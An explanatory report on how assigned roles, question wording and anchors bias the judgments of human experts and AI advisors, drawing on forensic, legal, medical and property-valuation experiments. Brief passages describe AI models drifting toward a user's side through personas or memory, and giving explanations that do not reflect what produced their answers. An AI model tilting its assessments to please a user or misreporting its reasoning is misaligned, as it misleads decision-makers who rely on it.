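# How assigned roles and question framing change the judgments of human experts and AI advisors

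## What elicitation, roles and frames are, and how bias is detected

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining a person's judgment about something uncertain, usually as a probability or a range. Agencies use it when they must decide before good data exist. The European Union's food safety authority, EFSA (2014), adopted formal guidance on it for that reason and because psychologists had found that experts' unaided judgments are often biased. EFSA defines it as a systematic, documented and reviewable process that ends in probability distributions (as reported in Sahlin et al., 2024, *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*). *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026*, by Nane, Hald and colleagues, is a recent example. Decision-makers now ask AI models the same kind of question.

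Suppose a food safety agency is considering a rule that would require every large poultry farm to vaccinate its flocks against salmonella. It has two studies from abroad, one encouraging and one discouraging, and no trial of its own. It wants to estimate the probability that the rule will work.

The agency first has to say what "work" means. In a summary from the University of Cambridge, the risk researchers William Sutherland and Mark Burgman give the example of asking how many diseased animals are in an area. Experts may differ over whether to count animals that have recovered, or infections that nobody has identified yet, and they will then disagree without knowing why. So the agency asks for the probability that reported human salmonella cases will fall by at least 20% within two years.

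It could put that question to a scientist on its own staff, a consultant for the vaccine maker, or a consultant for the farmers' association. Each of these is a role, a position that someone tells an advisor to occupy. If judgments of the same evidence differ between roles, the difference is a role effect.

Wording can also change the answer. A frame is one of several ways of describing the same facts. For example, a briefing can describe a vaccine as protecting 80% of flocks or as failing in 20% of them. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that switching between such descriptions changes the advice AI models give in high-stakes cases. An anchor is a number that the advisor sees before answering and that pulls the estimate towards it. If the agency's letter mentions that the minister hopes for 90%, the estimates will tend to be higher than if it mentions 30%, though neither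 figure is evidence about salmonella.

If the expert answers 70%, the agency can grade that forecast two years later with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If cases fell by 20%, the score is (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. If they did not, it is (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows. Glenn Brier's original 1950 formula adds the squared errors for both "it happens" and "it does not", so for yes-or-no events it gives exactly double this score and runs from 0 to 2. Anyone comparing published scores has to check which version the researchers used.

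A single score is weak evidence of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A well-calibrated expert's 70% forecasts come true about seven times in ten, and checking this takes many forecasts. An agency that considers a rule like this once a decade will never have enough of them, so it needs a way to detect bias that does not depend on outcomes.

### How an AI model receives a role

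A human consultant gets a role from an employer or a client, while an AI model gets it as text, which can be placed in several places. An application's developer can put it in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that users usually do not see. A one-sentence role is enough to make a difference, according to Anthropic's manual for developers, *Prompting best practices*. The manual's example makes the model a coding assistant specialising in Python and puts the user's question about sorting a list in a separate field. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise does not cover firms that build an advisor on another company's model, because they write their own system prompts.

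Users can also assign a role in an ordinary message, for instance by telling the model that it is advising the farmers' association. Even when they assign no role, a stored profile can affect the answer. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can personalise answers using past chats, saved memories, custom instructions and, on some plans, files and connected email. Someone who has spent months asking about the cost of farm regulation could get an answer tilted towards a farmer's concerns without asking for one.

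Researchers often call a role that a prompt gives to a model a persona, and it often includes a background, traits or goals. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to place a persona in a prompt. An assistant role describes the model itself ("you are a short seller", an investor who profits when a share price falls), while a user profile describes the person the model serves ("the user is a downside-focused investor").

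What a role assigns also matters. An expertise role, such as epidemiologist or malware analyst, assigns knowledge or a method but no preferred answer. An interest role, such as short seller or defence expert, assigns a side, a client or a goal. Tests of expertise roles should mainly check whether answers become more accurate, while tests of interest roles should check whether answers drift towards the assigned side. Some job titles imply both expertise and a goal. A risk manager, for example, is paid to avoid losses, so anyone testing that role should treat it as an interest role.

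### Three ways a role can act

A role can change which evidence the advisor gathers, how they weigh it, or what they report. A simple calculation using the agency's two foreign studies shows how much the results can differ.

Suppose the expert starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The encouraging study favours the claim 3 to 1, meaning its results would be three times as likely if the rule works as if it does not. The discouraging study opposes the claim 3 to 1. If the studies are independent, the expert applies Bayes' rule by multiplying: 1 × 3 × 1/3 = 1. The answer is still 50%.

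Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the encouraging study has a weight of +ln 3 and the opposing study has a weight of −ln 3. If a role multiplies the opposing study's weight by w, the odds become 3^(1 − w), and the probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

| What the role changes | Odds that the rule works | Belief | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (w = 1) | 1 | 50% | 50% |
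| Weighing: the opposing study gets half its weight (w = ½) | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 63% | 63% |
| Gathering: the opposing study never enters the file (w = 0) | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| Reporting: the advisor shades the number for the client | 1 | 50% | for example 75% |

Only the last row requires dishonesty. The vaccine maker's consultant may search for successful vaccination programmes and never come across the discouraging study. AI models can make the same mistake. OpenAI notes that when memory is on, ChatGPT may use information it has stored about a user to write web searches. OpenAI's example, a restaurant search that takes account of the user's diet, is harmless, but on a contested policy, a query shaped by the user's profile could return one-sided evidence.

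The consultant might instead read both studies but examine the unwelcome one more critically, finding fault with the sample, the climate or the breed of chicken, until it counts for half of what it should. More evidence does not remove this bias. With four studies on each side, all worth 3 to 1, an even-handed reader still ends at 50%, but a reader who halves the weight of every opposing study ends at odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.

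The agency sees only the stated number, so it can't tell how the advisor arrived at 75%. But different sources of bias need different remedies. Giving every advisor the same file addresses bias in gathering evidence, but not bias from other sources. When Asaad and colleagues did this with AI models reading company filings, most of the role effect remained.

Scoring helps discourage misreporting. An advisor who believes p and states q should expect a Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest, and so best, when q equals p. Someone who believes 50% expects a score of 0.3125 for saying 75%, compared with 0.25 for answering honestly. Expecting to be scored does much less to reduce biased weighing. An advisor who sincerely believes 75% expects a score of about 0.19 for saying so and sees no reason to change the answer.

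With an AI model, it is harder to separate how it weighs evidence from what it reports, because nobody can easily observe what the model "believes" apart from its output. The model's explanations don't help much either. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) cites earlier findings that a model's explanation of an answer may not reflect the factors that produced it.

### Showing bias without knowing the truth

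Nobody can tell whether a single forecast of 63% is biased, because nobody knows the true probability. But when two forecasts of the same event differ, at least one must be wrong, because there is only one true probability, as Spamann (2020) argues in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*.

Comparing the judgments of people in different roles shows the effect of the role only if the roles are assigned at random. Comparing the vaccine maker's consultant with the farmers' consultant proves little, because each may have picked a client whose case already looked strong. If a coin flip decides who works for whom, the two groups start out alike on average and the assignment is unrelated to the facts about salmonella, so a systematic gap in favor of the assigned side must come from the role. Spamann found such a gap among law students. Half of those assigned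 to argue for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with a fifth of those assigned to the respondent.

Reasonable people can disagree about a probability, but random assignment spreads those differences evenly across the groups. The remaining gap implies that the same person, reading the two studies, would have said 63% after heads and 37% after tails, which is hard to justify under any theory of probability.

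The gap also sets a minimum error. If q₁ and q₂ are the answers under the two roles, their average squared distance from the true probability is at least ((q₁ − q₂)/2)², whatever the true probability is. This minimum is about 0.017 for answers of 63% and 37%, and 0.0625 for 75% and 25%. It is an avoidable part of the Brier score, and the agency can compute it on the day the forecasts come in.

Comparing the two advisors' estimates does not show which advisor is wrong. If the true probability is 63%, only the farmers' consultant has misjudged. If it is 20%, both are too hopeful, though the farmers' consultant is less so. Spamann raises this possibility for lawyers. A neutral baseline, which is the judgment of an advisor with no side, client or goal, does not show who is wrong either. Asaad and colleagues measure movement from their baseline but do not claim that it is correct. If neutral analysts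 are usually too optimistic about new policies, an advisor hired by the opponents may be more accurate and still show a role effect.

This comparison is a kind of invariance test, which checks that an answer stays the same when something that should not matter is changed. AI models suit such tests well because a researcher can ask the same model the same question under every role, each time in a fresh conversation. However, a model may give different answers to an identical prompt, so Vardi and Sedoc first repeat the original question, and only then reorder the options or substitute equivalent wording. Their procedure does not support a recommendation that changes at either stage. They test the remaining recommendations on narrower and broader versions of the situation, where a different answer may be reasonable and shows only how widely the recommendation applies.

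A changed answer is evidence of bias only if the change to the prompt is irrelevant to the question. Vardi and Sedoc had independent raters classify a sample of their altered prompts, and the majority agreed with the intended category for 23 of 24. Role tests need the same care. If the prompt for the farmers' consultant also mentions that the vaccine failed in a neighbouring country, the answer should change because the prompt now contains relevant evidence.

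An advisor who says 50% to everything would also pass any invariance test, because its answers never change. Advisors should give the same answer when their role changes, but we can only tell whether that answer is good by comparing it with outcomes, where they exist.

### Fitted advice and changed facts

Clients want some role effects. Burgman, in the University of Cambridge summary, wants policy makers to be clear about whether they are asking for estimates of facts, predictions of events, or advice on what to do. Advice, unlike the other two, assumes that the expert shares the decision-maker's values and objectives. He and Sutherland think experts should stick to the evidence and not give advice. That rule is strict, and many people consult experts specifically for advice, but the distinction is useful even to those who reject the rule.

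Suppose the vaccination rule would save €100 million if it works and nothing if it fails. Going by expected money alone, a region where the rule costs €40 million should adopt it if the probability of success is above 40%, and a region where it costs €60 million should adopt it if the probability is above 60%. At 50%, an advisor should recommend the rule to the first region but not the second. It should still give both regions the same probability, so telling the first 50% and the second 30% would be an error. Even small distortions can change the decision here. Halving the weight of one study moved the answer from 50% to 63%, which is enough to reverse the decision in the second region.

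The same distinction applies to personalised AI. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to remember that a user is vegetarian and act accordingly, and few people would object if it suggested vegetarian recipes. But a vegetarian who asks how strong the evidence is that red meat causes heart disease should get the same assessment of the studies as a user who eats meat. Asaad and colleagues build this distinction into their test by asking each model for two scores, one for the evidence, which should not change with the role, and one for the user, which may.

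This distinction is harder to maintain when an advisor gathers evidence. The advisor can properly use a client's goals to choose which questions to research, but not which findings on a given question to include. For example, the farmers' association is entitled to more research on costs than the vaccine maker would commission.

Deliberately cautious estimates can also cause problems, because they mix a probability with an opinion about which mistake would be worse. If an expert believes 50% but says 30% "to be on the safe side", and the agency then adds its own safety margin, it counts the caution twice. The expert can avoid this by stating 50% and recommending caution separately.

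## Human experts assigned to a side: field records and randomised experiments

Trials can be used to study role effects because each side often hires its own expert to assess the same person. Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2008) collected risk scores from 23 trials of sex offenders in Texas. The experts had used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which a clinician rates psychopathic traits. Experts working for the prosecution gave higher scores than experts working for the defence. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) reports the difference as d = 1.03, which is a large effect.

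The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert scores higher than a randomly chosen defence expert half the time when d = 0, and about 77% of the time when d = 1.03.

Outside contested trials, experts using these instruments usually give the same offender very similar scores, according to a report by Murrie's team listed on Grantome, a grant database. Caroline Chevalier and colleagues surveyed 109 evaluators about the Static-99R, a checklist for estimating how likely a sex offender is to reoffend. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting the score that convey the lowest possible risk, according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score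 Reporting and Interpretation*. Adams and Jung (2020) scored offenders from Canadian sentencing decisions and compared the results with the experts' scores. Prosecution experts tended to give higher scores than the researchers did, but there were too few defence experts for a firm conclusion.

Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked litigators to state a minimum goal for a pending case and estimate the probability of achieving it or something better. The lawyers' predictions were biased towards their own side.

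### Why choice of side confounds these records

In the Texas trials, opposing experts assessed the same offenders, so the gap could come from differences between the experts but not between the cases. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) reports a survey of American forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. About 9% of the 206 who completed the survey would work only for the defence. Psychologists with less support for the death penalty, a view they held before any client hired them, were more likely to restrict themselves in this way.

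Lawyers' choice of experts can also create a gap between the two sides' scores. Suppose each side's lawyer consults two unbiased experts and calls the one whose score helps more. The higher of two random draws from a bell curve is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the lower is the same distance below it. The testifying experts' scores would then differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average, even though no expert adjusted a score to favour a side. The Texas figure is not strictly comparable, because offenders also differ from one another, but selection alone can produce a large gap.

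Even if lawyers approached experts at random, the experts who testified for each side would differ because experts choose which cases to accept. Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter (2016) asked 100 specialists in child witnesses to review a police interview with an alleged victim aged five, according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*. They randomly varied which side made the request and whether the interview contained many leading questions. Experts were more willing to testify for the prosecution when the interview was sound, and for the defence when it was suggestive. This is sensible, since experts should decline when they have nothing useful to say for a client.

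Lawyers who forecast the outcomes of their own cases are judging different cases. Eigen and Listokin (2012) note in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* that attorneys often choose their area of law, their side within it, their firm and their clients. A lawyer who picks cases that look strong will tend to accept some that look stronger than they are and turn away others that look weaker than they are. The lawyer will then be overconfident about the accepted cases, even if taking a side never changed the lawyer's mind.

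### Experts who did not know the assignment was random

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues staged a consulting job to separate the effect of a role from the effect of choosing it (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013). They offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on the PCL-R and the Static-99R. In exchange, the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of offender files, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

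The researchers paid 108 experts and randomly assigned each to the prosecution or the defence. Some weeks after the workshop, each expert returned and met briefly with a real attorney, who pretended to be hiring for the assigned side and hinted at future paid work. All the experts then scored offenders from the same four files.

Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. Short reports that the significant differences on the PCL-R ranged from d = 0.55 to d = 0.85, while differences on the Static-99R were smaller, from 0.14 to 0.42. If one expert were picked at random from each side, the prosecution's expert would give the higher score about 65% to 73% of the time on the PCL-R and 54% to 62% of the time on the Static-99R. Sources disagree on whether the Static-99R differences were statistically significant. Short reports that none were, while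 RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports that one in four was.

A likely reason for the contrast is that the PCL-R requires more judgment. Its evaluators have to decide, for example, whether someone is glib or superficially charming. The Static-99R relies mostly on recorded facts, such as age and earlier convictions. The pattern fits the idea that an assigned role affects experts' judgments only where there is some ambiguity, but two instruments are too few to establish this.

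Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the average gap between the two sides' scores on the PCL-R (which runs from 0 to 40) was about three points in the three main cases. When the researchers matched every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of pairs. If d is about 0.7, a three-point average gap implies a standard deviation of a little over four points. By this estimate, and assuming scores follow a bell curve, the role roughly doubled the share of pairs with a prosecution lead of more than six points, from 16% to about 31%.

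Not every expert showed the bias, and a shift in the average does not show whether a few experts moved a lot or many moved a little. The experts could not tell who was biased either. In follow-up surveys, all agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most considered themselves relatively free of it. Public-sector clinicians suspected private practitioners of bias, and older clinicians suspected younger ones.

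Real cases could produce larger effects than this experiment did, because experts often have long contact with the lawyer and receive a file that the lawyer has put together. But the experts in this experiment never had to defend their scores under cross-examination, and having to do so could make the effects smaller.

McAuliff and Arter's experiment had more mixed results. The experts favoured the side that had retained them, but only when the interview was not badly flawed. The bias appeared in which aspects of the interview they planned to emphasise in testimony, while their ratings of the child's accuracy and the interview's quality did not differ significantly by side. Experts can therefore give unbiased ratings and still present the court with a one-sided account of the reasons for them.

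### Law students and their own arguments

Spamann's classroom experiment shows how quickly an assigned role can change people's judgments. Over six semesters, 391 students at two American law schools argued an insider-trading case in groups of three. One student represented the petitioner (the government), one represented the respondent (the defendant), and one played a Supreme Court justice. In five of the semesters, students learned their roles in class, read for 15 to 30 minutes and argued for 10. About half of the petitioner's counsel expected the petitioner to win, compared with 40% of the justices and a fifth of the respondent's counsel.

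In the remaining semester, students had their roles for five days, and the gap was about the same. Spamann did not randomise the length of preparation, so this comparison is weaker than the one between roles. Still, the bias does not seem to take days to develop, and longer preparation does not remove it. Eigen and Listokin surveyed students after moot court competitions, for which the median student had prepared for more than 30 hours. These students also overwhelmingly thought the legal merits favoured the side they had drawn.

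Eigen and Listokin found that overconfident students did worse in advocacy, as judged by their legal writing instructors. Perhaps weaker students are both more confident and less persuasive, but the result does not support the defence some lawyers might make of this bias, that advocates argue a case better when they believe in it.

In a long series of experiments on settlement, George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues used a dispute about damages after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. In the 1993 version, 160 students read the same file as either plaintiff or defendant and predicted what a judge would award. Plaintiffs' predictions were on average $14,527 higher than defendants', a gap of nearly half the actual award of $30,560. Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner (2019) replicated this work in the laboratory.

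*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a variation of the experiment that changed only when participants learned their role. Those who read the file first and learned their role just before negotiating showed no such bias. This suggests that the bias arises when people read the file already knowing which side they are on. The finding is hard to apply to litigants, who know from the start whether they were the driver or the motorcyclist.

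### What causes the bias

Role effects can arise without a financial reason to favour one side, although money is the simplest explanation and may strengthen them in practice. Murrie's experts had reason to please the attorney, who had hinted at more work. But role effects also appeared among Spamann's students, who had no client and answered anonymously. In *Creating Convergence*, participants received money or course credit for predicting the judge's award accurately, and the control group's predictions still diverged.

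Loyalty and motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a conclusion one would like to be true, are harder to dismiss. Dan Simon and colleagues asked participants to investigate a cheating case on behalf of either a university or a student. Although they were told to be fair, participants came to want their side to win, and those who wanted it more were more biased. But if wanting their side to win fully explained the bias, the bias should disappear once the role ends and people are rewarded only for accuracy.

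Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, tested whether being assigned a side changes judgment, using 149 students in Bonn. Each student acted as an intern for the prosecution or the defence in the case of an employee accused of stealing from a company safe. After reading the evidence, the students spent 20 minutes sketching a pleading. Their work for that side was then over, and they earned €5 if they correctly predicted how a real German court had decided the case. Among the prosecution's interns, 64% predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of the defence's.

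The researchers then repeated the experiment with 92 students and paid €100 to one in ten of those who predicted correctly. Students took almost twice as long over the prediction, so they evidently cared about the money. The gap remained, at 56% against 40%. Neither result is strong on its own (one-sided p = 0.039 in the first experiment and p = 0.07 in the second), but the gaps are similar in size and direction, and they are consistent with what Spamann found in a larger sample.

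Engel and Glöckner attribute the persistence to coherence-based reasoning. According to this theory, people make sense of conflicting evidence by building the story that fits it best, then reassess each piece of evidence to fit that story. A role gives people a motive to favour one story, and once they have built it, they can keep believing it without that motive.

To measure the revaluation, the researchers had students rate similar evidence in everyday settings before they heard of the case. For example, the students rated whether to trust a bystander who was 95% sure of having recognised someone bringing flowers for a colleague. They rated the evidence again after predicting the verdict, on a scale from −500 to 500. The prosecution's interns lowered their ratings of the evidence for innocence by an average of 125 points and raised their ratings of the evidence for guilt by only 10. The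 defence's interns lowered their ratings of the evidence for guilt by 55 points and of the evidence for innocence by 16. Both groups mainly discounted the evidence against their own side.

In a statistical analysis, this revaluation accounted for the effect of the role on the predicted verdict. But students rated the evidence after predicting the verdict, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify their predictions.

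Selective gathering of evidence did not explain the gap. While writing their pleadings, the students could reopen any page of evidence, and those on both sides reopened the pages favouring guilt about equally often. But they had all been required to read the whole file first. The experiment therefore shows that a role can bias someone who has seen all the evidence, but provides little evidence about experts who decide what goes into the file.

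The most plausible account combines these explanations. A wish to win, or the task of arguing one side, shapes the first interpretation, and the tendency to seek coherence then preserves it. This would explain why people who learn their role after reading show no bias, and why a reward for accuracy comes too late to help people who knew their role before reading. How long the bias lasts is less clear, because Engel and Glöckner asked for predictions immediately after the pleading, and earlier research had found that coherence effects fade with time. Students who took longer than the median to decide showed no significant bias in either experiment. Thinking longer may have helped, or people who were less biased to begin with may have found the decision harder.

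### Remedies

If the bias comes from how people weigh the evidence, telling them to be neutral should have little effect. Spamann showed half of the students in two semesters a message reminding them that they had been advocates and asking for their opinion as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides' counsel was 26 percentage points with the message, compared with 31 among students who learned their role in class and did not see it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. Oddly, the message made students more likely overall to predict a win for the petitioner.

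Warnings have also failed to reduce the bias. When Babcock and Loewenstein told negotiators about it, the negotiators expected it in their opponents but seemed to think themselves immune. Short explained an expert witness's duties to some participants and found no reduction in allegiance, but the experiment had only 38 participants and could have detected only a very large effect.

Several researchers have tested whether prompting people who play expert witnesses to consider both sides reduces their allegiance. Melanie Sauerland and colleagues gave participants a letter from the defence or the prosecution that stressed that side's position, and this produced allegiance. Asking them to consider information for and against the reliability of a witness statement did not remove it, and neither did giving them three alternative scenarios. Arbiyah and colleagues introduced an alternative scenario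 before participants read the file, but found only a very small effect on judgments of guilt, and only after pooling two experiments. The letters in the second experiment had not created allegiance, so there was no bias for the scenario to remove.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026) summarise those experiments in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* and test a more demanding procedure. Their 159 participants were psychologists and psychology students who knew how German experts assess witness credibility. Each read an ambiguous case of alleged child sexual abuse on behalf of the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Half used the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method from intelligence work. They listed the evidence, marked each item as consistent or inconsistent with three hypotheses, deleted items that did not distinguish between them, and favoured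 the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

The matrix made no significant difference. Participants working for the defence still picked out more evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim. But even without the matrix, their credibility ratings did not differ significantly by client, so the experiment was a poor test of whether the method can correct a biased rating. The control group was also told to consider alternative hypotheses, as German courts require, so the experiment compared two levels of structure and does not show that structure is useless.

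These letters name a client and also highlight the evidence that suits that client, so someone who then emphasises that evidence may be responding to the lawyer's selection and not to the role. The combination is realistic because real experts receive such letters, but it makes the cause harder to identify than in Spamann's classroom, where counsel for both sides read the same materials.

Having people write down the weaknesses of their own case has had the best results of any remedy. Babcock and colleagues tried it with 98 business students, who negotiated in pairs over the motorcycle accident for points towards their grade. Plaintiffs' predictions of the award were $21,783 higher than defendants' without the exercise and $4,676 higher with it, and the smaller gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The share of pairs that failed to settle was 35% without the exercise and 4%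 with it. Only 23 pairs did the exercise, so the data are also compatible with a remaining gap of more than $15,000.

Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, repeated the exercise with 468 students from 12 law schools, who acted as counsel instead of as the parties. They also asked separately what the judge would award and what settlement would be fair whatever the judge awarded. Listing weaknesses eliminated the gap in predicted awards but barely changed the gap in fair settlements. The gap in predicted awards was only marginally significant to begin with, so eliminating it was a modest success.

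| Remedy | Measure | Gap between roles without it | Gap with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to be neutral (Spamann) | Share predicting that the petitioner wins | 31 points | 26 points |
| €100 reward for accuracy instead of €5 (Engel and Glöckner) | Share predicting conviction | 14 points | 16 points |
| Matrix of competing hypotheses (Otzipka and Volbert) | Credibility rating, 0 to 100 | 6 points | 8 points |
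| Listing own weaknesses, as a party (Babcock and colleagues) | Predicted award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Listing own weaknesses, as counsel (Stark and Milyavsky) | Predicted award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Listing own weaknesses, as counsel (Stark and Milyavsky) | Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

A negative figure means that the defendant's side gave the higher estimate.

This exercise might work when general instructions do not because asking for weaknesses makes people retrieve evidence that, on Engel and Glöckner's account, they have discounted. People who already believe they are being fair can read "consider both sides" and change nothing. The matrix of competing hypotheses was just as concrete as this exercise, so concreteness alone can't explain the difference. But the matrix's users chose which evidence to enter and rated it themselves, so someone with a settled view could fill it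 in to match that view.

Participants in *Creating Convergence* may have narrowed the gap just by adjusting their numbers in the direction the instructions indicated, without rethinking the evidence. The instructions also told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and told defendants the reverse. Stark and Milyavsky deleted one sentence that they considered too suggestive but kept this passage, so their replication can't rule out this explanation. An experiment that asked for weaknesses without saying which way people usually err would show whether considering weaknesses narrows the gap on its own.

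Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues tried the exercise where it would be most useful, with practising lawyers predicting the outcomes of their own cases, but could not reproduce the benefit. They suggested that people with more invested in a real outcome may resist the correction. Mark Schweizer (2018) reported success with another method, in which participants separately estimated the inputs to a Bayesian calculation and then saw the result. Spamann, who describes that work, notes that it involved neither lawyers nor legal questions.

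### Advising without an opponent

Most of these experiments used students and mock cases, and the practising experts who took part came from a few court-related occupations. Doctors are a different kind of advisor because they have a client but no opposing side. In *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves* (2011), Peter Ubel and colleagues gave doctors hypothetical choices in which one option carried a higher risk of death but avoided other harms. The doctors were more likely to choose that option for themselves than to recommend it to a patient.

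This effect of the advisor's role is not necessarily an error. The doctors may have judged the probabilities the same way but given survival more weight when the life was someone else's. They may also have assumed that patients care more about survival than doctors do, or have worried about blame if a patient died. Researchers cannot tell which from the recommendations alone and would also need the doctors' probability estimates.

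In Stark and Milyavsky's experiment, the gap in predicted awards between student lawyers on opposing sides was smaller (d = 0.24) than the gaps between students playing the parties in the two earlier experiments (d = 0.42 and 0.76). They therefore considered whether being one step away from the decision makes an advisor more objective. The comparison is loose, since the participants, wording and setting also differed. When asked what would be fair, the student lawyers were about as far apart (d = 0.49) as the parties had been in 1993 (d = 0.53).

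## Experiments on wording, anchors and background information in human expert judgment

Experts' answers can also shift when nobody has assigned them a side. Psychologists have changed the judgments of doctors, estate agents, judges and fingerprint examiners by rewording the same facts, mentioning a number or adding a detail about the case. Even the layout of an answer form can change the probability an expert gives. Whoever writes the question can cause these effects unintentionally.

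### Survival rates and mortality rates

Barbara McNeil and colleagues tested gain and loss wording on 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). Each person imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients out of 100 were alive at each stage, and others read how many had died. Out of 100 patients, 10 died around the time of surgery and none died during radiation, but after five years 34 surgery patients were alive, compared with 22 radiation patients.

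Daniel Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that 84% of physicians chose surgery when they read survival rates, compared with 50% when they read mortality rates. The mortality rates probably made the operation seem riskier, because having no deaths instead of ten seems like a larger improvement than having 100 survivors instead of 90.

The wording shifted choices in the same direction in all three groups, so medical training did not prevent the effect in physicians. McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery was more attractive when they named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the chance of being alive at each stage. These two effects are weaker evidence of bias, because a treatment's name gives a physician a good deal of information about it, and life expectancy does not show when the deaths occur.

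The physicians chose a treatment and did not estimate any probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that wording can change which option an expert prefers, but not that it changes what the expert thinks will happen.

Later work supports the effect but suggests it is moderate. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated a different framing problem, about two programmes to fight a deadly disease, with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They found an effect of d = 0.60, about half the original estimate. Alexander Steiger and Anton Kühberger (2018) reanalysed an older meta-analysis, corrected it for selective publication, and got d = 0.52. Most participants in these studies were not experts, so the figures may not apply to physicians.

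### Anchors in property valuation

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) took 47 estate agents and 54 students to inspect a house and asked them to value it. Everyone received the same information about the house and recent sales nearby, except that the listing price was one of four figures between $119,900 and $149,900 (Lin, 2015, *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*). The agents, who had nine years' experience on average, gave a mean valuation of $114,204 when they saw the lowest listing price and $128,754 when they saw the highest.

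Researchers often express such results as an anchoring index, the difference between the average answers divided by the difference between the anchors. An index of 0% means people ignored the anchor, and 100% means their answers moved as far as the anchor did. For these agents, the index is 14,550 / 30,000, or 49%.

Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, found almost the same index, 46%, among 170 Polish property professionals. They first asked five experts to value a flat from a short description, and the valuations averaged 217,000 złoty. They then sent the professionals the same description with one added sentence giving a proposed price of either 139,000 or 295,000 złoty. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports a higher index, 67%, for estate agents.

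Kazak and colleagues' analysis can't support their conclusion that experience did not protect the professionals from anchors. They correlated years of experience with valuation error, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. If experienced people resisted anchors, they would make smaller overestimates after the high anchor and smaller underestimates after the low one. These changes would largely cancel out, so the correlation could be close to zero even if experience helped a great deal.

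### Anchors in criminal sentencing

A listing price may reflect something the seller knows. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested numbers that conveyed no such information. As Englich describes in *Blind or Biased?* (2006), practising judges and prosecutors, averaging 13 years' experience, read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, which they were told was random. They said whether the demand was too high, too low or just right, and chose a sentence. Those who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences.

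Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so the researchers had a group of junior lawyers produce it themselves by throwing dice loaded to give a three or a nine. Most of the lawyers (79%) said the demand was irrelevant to their decision, but those who threw a nine gave sentences averaging 7.8 months, compared with 5.3 for those who threw a three.

A sentencing demand from someone with no legal training can also influence trial judges. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges gave sentences almost eight months longer when the student demanded 34 months instead of 12.

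| Experts | Anchors | Average answers | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents (Northcraft and Neale) | $119,900 and $149,900 | $114,204 and $128,754 | 49% |
| Polish property professionals (Kazak and colleagues) | 139,000 and 295,000 złoty | 195,882 and 267,508 złoty | 46% |
| Judges, demand from a student (Mussweiler and colleagues) | 12 and 34 months | almost 8 months apart | about 36% |
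| Junior lawyers, demand from dice (*Playing dice with criminal sentences*) | 3 and 9 months | 5.3 and 7.8 months | 42% |

Anchors also affect people who have a side to defend. Englich reports that defence lawyers recommend longer sentences after hearing a higher demand from the prosecution, apparently without noticing its influence. She suggests that defendants might do better if the defence spoke first.

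### How large anchoring effects are, and whether expertise helps

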